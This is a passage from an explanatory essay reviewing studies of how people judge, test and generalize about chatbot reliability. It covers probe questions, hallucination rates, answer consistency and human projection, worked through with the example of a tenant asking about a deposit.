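The Jarvis experiment predates ChatGPT, and its robot was imaginary. Researchers have since asked people about language models they can use themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most of a representative US sample ascribed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. Frequent users ascribed more, but the survey doesn't show whether using ChatGPT led them to this view or holding this view led them to use it more.

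In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what leads people to these views. In November 2024, they recruited 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips on using them. The third presented them as companions that understand people and show empathy, and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend.

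All participants then rated LLMs on 40 capacities, such as knowing things, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers used a statistical analysis to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Kind of capacity | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (including knowing things) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
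| Emotional (including having intentions) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The video referred to five of the 40 capacities, so some participants may just have repeated what they heard. But the overall effect remained when the researchers left those five out.

However, people who saw the companion video did not trust LLMs more. Their average agreement that they trusted the results was 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video, and the other two groups were in between. So a video can lead people to attribute more of a mind to LLMs without making them more likely to believe their answers.

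In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants to see whether the videos affected reliance. They rated ten of the capacities, again including "knowing things". The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from a made-up LLM named Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. The researchers counted a participant as relying on Theta if the participant's answer matched Theta's.

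The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% after no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video. The machine video made people more cautious when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all four groups.

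This is limited evidence that ascribing more mental capacities to LLMs in general does not make people follow a particular LLM's answers. The videos changed the ratings only modestly, and nothing important depended on the quiz. The result might differ for someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for a year.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) asks whether people who ascribe mental states to chatbots believe what they say or only endorse the wording. If they do believe it, they could be overestimating what chatbots can do, which might lead them to trust chatbots too much. The follow-up experiment can't settle this, because a participant could sincerely believe that LLMs know things and still judge each of Theta's answers by its explanation.

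Asking whether a chatbot can "know things" is also different from asking whether it knows a given fact. Most people would agree that their doctor knows things, but they might doubt that the doctor knows the deadline for returning a deposit. Chen and colleagues report averages for groups of capacities, so the result for "knowing things" is combined with results for abilities such as "doing computations", which few people would deny to an LLM. To test directly whether people think a chatbot knows a fact, experimenters could show them its answer to a question about tenancy law and ask whether it knows the deadline. By varying whether the answer is right and whether its wording is firm or hesitant, they could find out whether sounding sure affects judgments about a chatbot as much as Steve's confidence affected judgments about him.

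The follow-up suggests that people's views of what LLMs can do can change. Average cognitive ratings on the ten capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, even though the models improved in that time. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But they also screened participants in the follow-up by frequency of LLM use instead of self-reported knowledge of AI, which could explain some of the drop.

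Using Theta for a few minutes may also have lowered participants' ratings. Some participants rated the capacities before the quiz and others afterwards. Among those who had seen the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 before the quiz and 5.41 after it. Among those who had seen the tool video, it was 5.33 before and 4.79 after. Across all four groups, the difference was not significant, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds up, trying a chatbot on eight questions can undo some of what a video led people to believe about it.

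## Trying out a chatbot with a few questions

Eight questions to Theta may have been enough to lower people's opinion of LLMs in general. Many people test chatbots in a similar way on purpose. Before asking about her deposit, the tenant might ask the chatbot five questions she already knows the answers to, see it get all five right, and decide to trust it. Each of these questions is a probe, a question that a user asks an AI system to find out how far to trust it.

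### What five right answers show

Suppose her five probes are a random sample of the questions she will want to ask. This is the best case for her test, because her way of choosing them doesn't favor easy questions. If the chatbot gets a share *e* of such questions wrong, its chance of getting any one right is 1 − *e*, and its chance of getting *n* right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. A chatbot that gets 30% of tenancy questions wrong would still get all five probes right about one time in six, since 0.7^5 is about 0.17.

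So passing the test doesn't rule that chatbot out. Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For *n* questions, the cutoff is the error rate *e* that solves (1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A perfect score on five questions therefore rules out only error rates above about 45%.

| Right answers in a row | Highest error rate still compatible with the result | Chance that a chatbot with a 10% error rate does this well | Chance that a chatbot with a 30% error rate does this well |
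|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A single mistake raises the limit a good deal. Four right answers out of five are compatible with error rates of up to 66%.

The 45% is an upper limit on the chatbot's error rate, not an estimate of it. What the tenant should believe also depends on what she thought beforehand. Suppose she considered it equally likely that the chatbot was right on 95% of tenancy questions or on 70%. The better chatbot would answer all five of her questions correctly 77% of the time, and the worse one 17% of the time. Five right answers should therefore raise her confidence that she has the better one from 50% to about 82%.

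Trying several chatbots and keeping whichever passes makes the test weaker. If a user gives a five-question test to three chatbots that are each right 70% of the time, there is a 42% chance that at least one gets every question right.

### The questions people choose

The questions people use to test a chatbot are rarely a random sample. A user can check an answer only if she already knows the correct one, so she asks about the capital of Ohio, her own job or the plot of a film she has seen. Most of this is common knowledge, which appears often in LLMs' training text, and the models usually get it right. Later, she will need answers about things she doesn't know, and often about things that few people know.

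Suppose the chatbot gets 98% of common-knowledge questions right but only 70% of tenancy questions. If she asks it five common-knowledge questions, it has a 90% chance of answering them all correctly, and if she asks twenty, a 67% chance. Asking more of them helps her estimate its accuracy on common knowledge, but she learns nothing about its accuracy on tenancy unless reliability on one subject carries over to another. The calculation in the table would mislead her about tenancy questions, because twenty right answers on common knowledge would seem to rule out an error rate of 30%.

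She will also mark a wrong answer as right if she believes something false about her own trade and the chatbot makes the same mistake.

Early interviews suggest people are partly aware of the problem. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), one participant found the chat easier to trust when it affirmed what they had already figured out. Another thought they should probably check an answer on a subject they knew nothing about. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't help someone who has no easy way to check.

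### Right once and right every time

Even a well-chosen test question shows only that the chatbot answered it correctly once. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time, and rewording it can also change the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models could answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

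*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, which means they got at least one answer wrong in about 19 of the 136 families on average. Yet given several tries, each of the five produced at least one right answer in every family, so they lacked consistency, not ability.

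Weaker models did far worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. One right answer from a small, fast model therefore deserves much less weight.

The figures probably overstate the problem for a question like the tenant's. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so they were selecting questions that models tend to get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The test also covers simple skills, not recall of obscure facts, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would give the tenant one deadline today and another tomorrow.

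### What a chatbot does when it lacks the answer

Models also differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions in law, health, business and other fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

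Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 imply one of the highest rates, about 69%.

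The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures one can work out roughly what happens to every hundred questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or none | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
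| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right and also the most wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about 76% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 96% of Argon's. A user who wants as many right answers as possible would prefer Fable, and a user who can't check any of them might prefer Argon. (These are difficult questions, because the firm removed those that most models had mastered, and the test is about recall. A chatbot that looks things up on the web could do better.)

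The tenant's five questions would not reveal this difference. If both models can name the capital of Ohio, they give the same answer. Their responses differ only on questions they can't answer, and she has avoided asking those.

A user's results may also go out of date when a new model replaces the one she tested, so she would have to test again. Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. On one coding test, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

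### How people test chatbots

Researchers know more about how people check single answers than about how they try out a chatbot before relying on it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans who use AI. Most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources the chatbot gives. In another survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), everyday users often described checking as routine rather than a sign of distrust. They checked facts, numbers and material for work.

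But people don't check everything. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people searched for information with a chatbot and then explained how they had decided whether to trust it. Of these, 33 said they always check, 115 said they check in some circumstances, and 51 didn't mention checking. Most said they relied on intuition and looked further when an answer sounded wrong.

Checking only the answers that sound wrong can catch errors, but it gives a misleading record of the chatbot's reliability. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's last 100 answers were wrong, but only five of those sounded wrong to the tenant. She checks those five and finds the errors. She remembers the other 15 wrong answers as right, so she thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%.

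In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), which observed people searching, one participant accepted an answer because it sounded logical and considered the question "basically already answered". Others checked a website, and one recommended questioning ChatGPT again. The study found no significant correlation between trying to verify an answer and ending up with the right one. Checking may still help, since people may check more when a question is hard, which would hide some of the benefit. Asking the same chatbot again is also a weaker check than reading an independent source.

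Checking answers takes effort, which is a problem even for people whose task is to evaluate them. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged responses from several LLMs in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and missed well-written errors.

The closest thing to a study of such test questions mostly covers people who know a lot about AI. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, 82% of whom had done "vibe-testing", which means judging a model by trying it on one's own prompts. They most often used tasks from their own work and compared different models' answers side by side. Some ran the same prompt several times or kept a stock of favourite test questions. These methods are better than asking a simple factual question, such as the capital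 of Ohio, but only about three of the 51 volunteers were non-technical users.

Itzhak and colleagues also found that the choice of questions can change which model looks better. They had an LLM rewrite standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user, and LLM judges then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. In one pairing, the same model won 3% of the comparisons on the original problems, 6% when the problems were rewritten without tailoring them to the user, and 77% when they were rewritten for a beginner. The effect may differ in size with human judges, but it is a reason to test a chatbot on the kind of question one plans to ask.

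### What people heard beforehand

The tenant's opinion may also depend on what she had heard about the chatbot before trying it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 Americans each work with one of six models, the newest from 2025. Participants first saw a page introducing the model, with ratings for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a more capable model for another third, and a less capable one for the rest.

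Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people who had read an understated one. They then used it to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and make up funny acronyms. Afterwards the gap between the two groups' ratings was smaller but still there. The quality of their work depended on which model they had actually used, with no detectable effect from the description.

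Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted how much each person's opinion had changed. They found that they could predict the change from whether the model had met the person's expectations and from how much more capable the person felt after working with it, but not from the quality of the work.

The title overstates the evidence. Participants did correct for a misleading description, and they corrected more when it was more misleading. The measure of quality was also rough. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. This noise would make even a real link between quality and opinion hard to detect.

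None of the tasks had a single correct answer, either. The groups' reports of whether the model had met their expectations differed most on the acronym task, which was the most open-ended but also came last. A chatbot's reputation probably influences the result less when the questions are factual, at least if the tenant counts right answers instead of going by her general impression. She could write down the correct answers before she starts, so that she isn't tempted to be generous to a chatbot she has heard good things about.

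### A better set of questions

Few people will ask sixty test questions on every subject, but they can choose a smaller number more carefully. The tenant could find a list of common questions with answers from a tenants' advice organization and pick twenty by rolling a die. These would be much closer to a random sample of the questions she cares about, and she could mark the chatbot's answers against the list without knowing the law. She would learn more from a score of 17 out of 20 than from a perfect score on five questions about films. The list would still contain mostly common problems, so she should expect a somewhat lower score on unusual ones.

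She could then ask two or three of the questions again in different words, ideally in a new conversation, because in the old one the chatbot's earlier answer is part of the text it works from, and it may repeat that answer. Instead of asking how long a landlord has to return a deposit, she could say that she moved out on 1 March and ask for the latest date on which she should have her money. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. She learns less if they agree, because a chatbot can make the same mistake every time. The repeats don't count towards her twenty questions because they aren't new.

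To find out whether the chatbot guesses, she needs a question with no true answer. She could make up a court case with ordinary-sounding names, search to make sure it doesn't exist, and ask what the court decided about the deposit. A good reply would be that the chatbot can't find the case.

One question of this kind is a weak test, because a chatbot that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer would still avoid guessing 41% of the time. It would avoid guessing on three in a row only 7% of the time, while a chatbot that guesses on 4% would avoid it 88% of the time. Asking about three invented cases could therefore reveal a difference between two models that perform equally well on five easy questions.

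This calculation assumes that a chatbot handles an invented case like any other question it can't answer. But it might be better at detecting fake cases than gaps in its knowledge of real law. Asking a few obscure but real questions, with answers she can look up afterwards, would help to check for this.

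## Predicting the next answer from the last one

The tenant can use a score of 17 out of 20 to estimate roughly how the chatbot does on questions like the twenty she picked. Most users see only one answer, decide whether it was any good, and ask about something else. If the chatbot correctly tells the tenant which court hears deposit claims, she may expect it to know the filing deadline too, but she probably won't change her mind about whether it can solve equations. Generalization means inferring from how a system did on one question how it will do on another.

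Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected thousands of these inferences to find out whether people end up using a model on questions it can answer. People choose what to ask, so a model's usefulness depends on both its ability and their guesses about that ability.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Both can do all arithmetic. Model 1 can do nothing else, while Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Their example has no numbers, so suppose a user has 100 questions: 50 on arithmetic, 25 on single-variable calculus and 25 on multivariable calculus.

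After trying Model 1, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic and gives it the 50 arithmetic questions. After seeing Model 2 solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can also do arithmetic and gives it all 100 questions.

| | Questions given to the model | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2, trusted with everything | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
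| Model 2, if the user knew its gap | 75 | 75 | 0 | 100% |

Model 2 can answer every question that Model 1 can, and 25 more, so it would do at least as well on any fixed set of questions. Its share of right answers is lower here only because the user chose the questions and misjudged one subject.

Whether the user is worse off with Model 2 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model 2 produces 25 more right answers than Model 1, along with 25 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. The user should prefer Model 1 if wrong answers do more harm than that, as they might for an engineer, and Model 2 if they do less.

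Vafa and colleagues also prove that this can happen with almost any two models where one can answer everything the other can. The only conditions are that the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. A user who asked the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, would see scores of 0% and 100%. The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but real users don't choose questions this way, so experiments are needed to measure how often they come close.

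### What changes people's minds

The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. A participant first read a question, which the paper calls *x*, and estimated how likely an LLM was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw the LLM's response to a different question, *x*′, and could revise the estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey did not name the LLM.

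The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that developers use to test models. Fifty-seven of the tasks are the subjects in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which include law, chemistry and moral philosophy. The other 22 are from BIG-Bench Hard, which has puzzles such as tracking football players as they swap positions.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates did not change, which makes sense because two random questions usually have little to do with each other. A purely random survey would have recorded mostly unchanged estimates, so the researchers collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and then showed participants more pairs of that kind. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

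They kept the last 492 pairs as a test, asking at least eight people about each and recording whether the majority had changed their estimate. BERT predicted this with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the LLM got *x*′ right had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. The content of the questions therefore affects people's estimates beyond whether the tasks match, and people respond to it similarly enough for a computer to learn the pattern.

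The figure of 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would rank ordinary pairs, because the test pairs were easier to tell apart. Two thirds of them came from the 1% that the trained model had rated most likely to change people's minds, and the rest came from the 1% it had rated least likely. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs changed most people's estimates, so at least a third of the pairs in the top group did not.

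The researchers then had BERT predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs, once assuming the LLM had answered *x*′ correctly and once assuming it had not. On average, BERT predicted a 0.46 chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 0.32 chance after a right one. These figures are only predictions, but Vafa and colleagues say the survey responses show the same pattern.

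Reacting more to mistakes may be sensible. Suppose the tenant thinks the chatbot has a 70% chance of getting a first question right. If a right answer would make her 3 points more confident about a second question, a wrong answer should make her 7 points less confident. The two changes must balance on average (0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7), because if she expected her confidence to rise or fall, she should have adjusted it already. People who expect a system to be right should therefore change their estimates more after a mistake than after a right answer, and they may not bother to report a change as small as 3 points.

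Difficulty also matters. BERT predicted that people would hardly react if an LLM correctly answered a basic question about colour, but that a wrong answer would make them doubt it on a complex chemistry question, presumably because they expect anyone who knows chemistry to know colours. However, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams, and errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their reliance on it significantly more than errors on hard ones.

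Some of the survey participants' inferences were wrong. After seeing an LLM correctly work out how much of any extra income people spend, participants were more confident that it could do a short sum of single-digit numbers. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the income question right but the sum wrong. It also correctly answered one question about football players swapping positions and failed another with almost the same wording.

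### The score that reversed the ranking

Vafa and colleagues compared eight LLMs to find out which ones people would misjudge most. Their measure, weighted accuracy, uses a person's confidence *b*, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer a question correctly. The person scores *b* if the model is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, where α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

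The weight α corresponds to how sure someone should be before using the model. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model does more good than harm on average when its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99, which might suit someone asking about a dangerous combination of medicines.

Four of the eight models are enough to show the pattern. Alpaca is the smallest of the four, and GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight.

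| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, where Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so people who must avoid mistakes may do worse with a more capable model.

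### Problems with the reversal

The evidence for the reversal is much weaker than the evidence from the survey. The gap between first and last place is 0.103 at the 50% threshold but only 0.013 at 99%. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the researchers give no margin of error. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong. A good model gets fewer wrong, so GPT-4's score in particular may depend on a small part of the sample. When the researchers measured performance with cross-entropy instead, GPT-4 was still best at 95% and fell to last only at 99%.

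The researchers simulated people's confidence in GPT-4 on these questions rather than asking anyone to rate its chances. If BERT predicted that seeing an answer would change nothing, they kept the person's original estimate. Otherwise, they moved it towards the average estimate that people gave after seeing a right or wrong answer. This could blur important differences between questions, such as when a participant suspected that a computer would fail one particular puzzle.

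A deeper problem is that the measure can score a better model below a weaker one, even when the user is perfectly calibrated about both. A user might know exactly how reliable two models are but be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. One model is right 90% of the time, so she is 90% confident in each of its answers. The other is right half the time, so she is 50% confident in each of its answers. At the 50% threshold, the better model scores 0.82 and the weaker one 0.50. At the 99% threshold, the better model scores 0.17 and the weaker one still scores 0.50.

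Over 100 questions, the better model's 90 right answers score 0.9 each, for a total of 81. Its 10 wrong answers score 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 each, for a total of 99. Together they score 180 out of a possible 1,080. The better model does badly because she is rightly confident in it, so she is also confident in the few answers that are wrong.

A more capable model can therefore rank last at the 99% threshold even when nobody has misjudged it. The model wouldn't harm this user either, because her confidence never exceeds 90%, so she would use neither model if she required 99% confidence. The measure treats her 90% confidence as if she had come close to using the answer.

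The same seems to be true of the simulated users. At the 99% threshold, a score is close to the average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca imply an average confidence in those questions of about 63% and 61%, far below the threshold. A better test would let people choose which questions to give each model, with a realistic penalty for mistakes, and count how many the model got wrong.

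A small comparison in the paper's appendix is more direct evidence that people misread LLMs, because it uses people's own estimates. Participants judged sets of answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, knowing that each set came from either a person or an AI but not which. When they were equally confident that a person and an LLM would get the next question right, the person usually did better. Their confidence also tracked accuracy more closely for people than for LLMs. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes this as people predicting other people well and LLMs poorly. But participants could not have adjusted for an LLM's quirks without knowing they were judging one, and the comparison covered only two subjects.

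Each inference also started from a single answer. A tenant who has watched a chatbot answer twenty questions has seen more of its gaps and might be less impressed by one clever reply. Vafa and colleagues suggest that one could combine single-answer inferences mathematically to predict what people believe after several answers, but they did not test this.

### Whether newer models are easier to predict

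Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the survey with models from 2025 or 2026. *A benchmark of expert level academic questions* (2026) reports that LLMs now get more than 90% of MMLU questions right, and MMLU supplied 57 of the survey's 79 tasks. A participant who predicted success on every MMLU question would now be right at least nine times out of ten. People could still overestimate newer models on harder questions, so a useful repeat would need different material.

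Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why one right answer is a good sign of another in people but may not be in LLMs. Exams work for people because they usually misunderstand an idea, such as a haiku, in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. Someone who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally recognize one. An LLM might give the right explanation and still fail in ways that no person would.

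"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions or to edit one. It also misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse in it, and then correctly said that its verse did not rhyme.

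All seven models are now old, and more recent evidence suggests that stronger models have fewer gaps of this kind. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models a calculation and then a changed version in which the usual method gives the wrong result. When a model had solved the original problem, it still failed the changed version 3% to 36% of the time, depending on which of nine setups was used. Weaker models failed more often. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the failures in every case but did not eliminate them. In the clearest example of a formula applied outside its proper range, seven of the nine setups returned exactly the wrong numbers the researchers had predicted.

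Generalizing from one kind of task to a very different one is riskier, even with strong models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its excellent scores in reasoning and coding. A programmer who had seen Fable fix difficult code would have had little reason to expect such a low score.

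When a chatbot correctly tells a tenant how to file a deposit claim, the answer is probably better evidence than it was in 2024 that the chatbot can handle a closely related question, at least for the strongest models. It is still poor evidence that the chatbot can read the floor plan of the tenant's flat.

### One assistant with several jobs

People often use one chatbot for several unrelated tasks in the same sitting. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether users' experience with a chatbot on one task affects what they expect from it on the next.

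The 240 participants, all American adults, did three tasks with what they believed was a single AI assistant. They checked sentences for grammar, planned a day of travel and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, a participant either answered alone or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers had written the AI's answers in advance to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They also varied the order of the tasks.

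For every 10 points of extra confidence people had in the AI at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their beliefs from one task to another.

But some people may just be more optimistic about AI than others, and would give high estimates in every task even if no experience carried over. In the experiment, people's starting estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. Analyses in the paper's appendix help to separate the two explanations.

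| What was 10 points higher in the earlier task | Difference in the first estimate for the next task |
|---|---|
| Final confidence in the AI, main analysis | 3.0 points |
| Final confidence in the AI, simpler analysis | 4.3 points |
| The AI's actual accuracy | 0.9 points |
| Final confidence, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 points (not significant) |

The last row adjusts for differences between people, and almost no relationship between one answer and the next remains. But this adjustment probably removes too much. Someone who happened to start the second task with a high estimate would tend to finish it with one too, and with only two transitions per person, this lowers the result.

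The AI's actual accuracy is the best guide, because the researchers controlled it by varying the order of the tasks. People who had just seen the AI get 90% right expected more of it than people who had just seen it get 30% right, and participants' personalities can't explain that. The difference was only about 5 points, however (60 × 0.088), so experience does seem to carry over, but probably by less than the headline figure. The AI always got 90% on the picture task and 30% on the grammar task, so the kind of task could also have had some effect.

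Biswas and colleagues also treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. If all a person knows about two new chatbots is that one got 90% of some questions right and the other got 30%, it is reasonable to expect slightly more of the first on other tasks. A chatbot that is good at one thing is often good at others, though the exceptions can be as extreme as Fable's trouble with pictures. Whether a carry-over of 5 points is too much depends on how strongly a real system's abilities are correlated, and the scripted AI had no real abilities.

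Within each task, people learned slowly. Before starting, participants said what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these answers to work out how firmly each person held their opinion. For example, someone whose 70% estimate is as firm as if they had seen 7 right answers out of 10 should drop to 7 out of 11, or about 64%, after a mistake. Participants typically moved only about half as far as this calculation required, which would leave that person at about 67%. Errors in measuring how firm people's opinions were may explain part of the shortfall, since they would also make people look less responsive. The strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds.

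Slow learning makes a wrong first impression last longer. The odds that participants let the AI answer were about 21% higher with ten extra points of confidence in the AI, and about 14% lower with ten extra points of confidence in themselves. A tenant just impressed by how the chatbot polished her letter might therefore be slightly more willing to accept the deadline it gives her, and one correct or incorrect deadline wouldn't change her opinion much. She would also rarely find out straight away whether the deadline was right, whereas the participants got feedback after every round.

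People still trust an AI system more with some tasks than with others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the same AI agent for five tasks, and their trust differed significantly between them. They trusted it least to draft an email, and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve the result. They may have expected no more mistakes in the email than in the agent's advice, but been more cautious because they could ignore advice and couldn't take back a sent email.

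## Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

A tenant asks a chatbot how many days there are between 1 March and 15 April, and it gets the number wrong. She will probably doubt what it tells her about eviction law too. Her doubt would be reasonable if a lawyer had made the mistake, since people who have mastered eviction law can normally count days. But a chatbot's mistake may be much weaker evidence that it doesn't know the law. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

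Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for assuming that what is hard, easy or similar for people is so for an AI as well. They looked for it in three experiments in which people predicted answers to maths problems, delegated such problems, or read a real parenting chatbot's mistakes.

### What one answer reveals about ability

Dreyfuss and Raux start with an "ability model" of how people judge one another. In this model, each person has a level of ability in a subject, and each question has a level of difficulty. A person is more likely to succeed if their ability is higher or the question is easier.

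Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak in a subject. A strong one gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 70% and 10% right. If 100 strong and 100 weak chatbots are given an easy question, 5 strong and 30 weak ones fail, so a chatbot that fails has a 5 in 35 chance of being strong, or 14%. On a hard question, 40 strong and 90 weak ones fail, which makes the chance 40 in 130, or 31%. Failing the easy question is therefore stronger evidence that the chatbot is weak in the subject.

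A correct answer to the hard question is better evidence that a chatbot is strong than a correct answer to the easy one. Sixty strong and 10 weak chatbots answer the hard question correctly, so one that does has an 86% chance of being strong. A correct answer to the easy question raises the chance only to 58%, because most weak chatbots get it right too.

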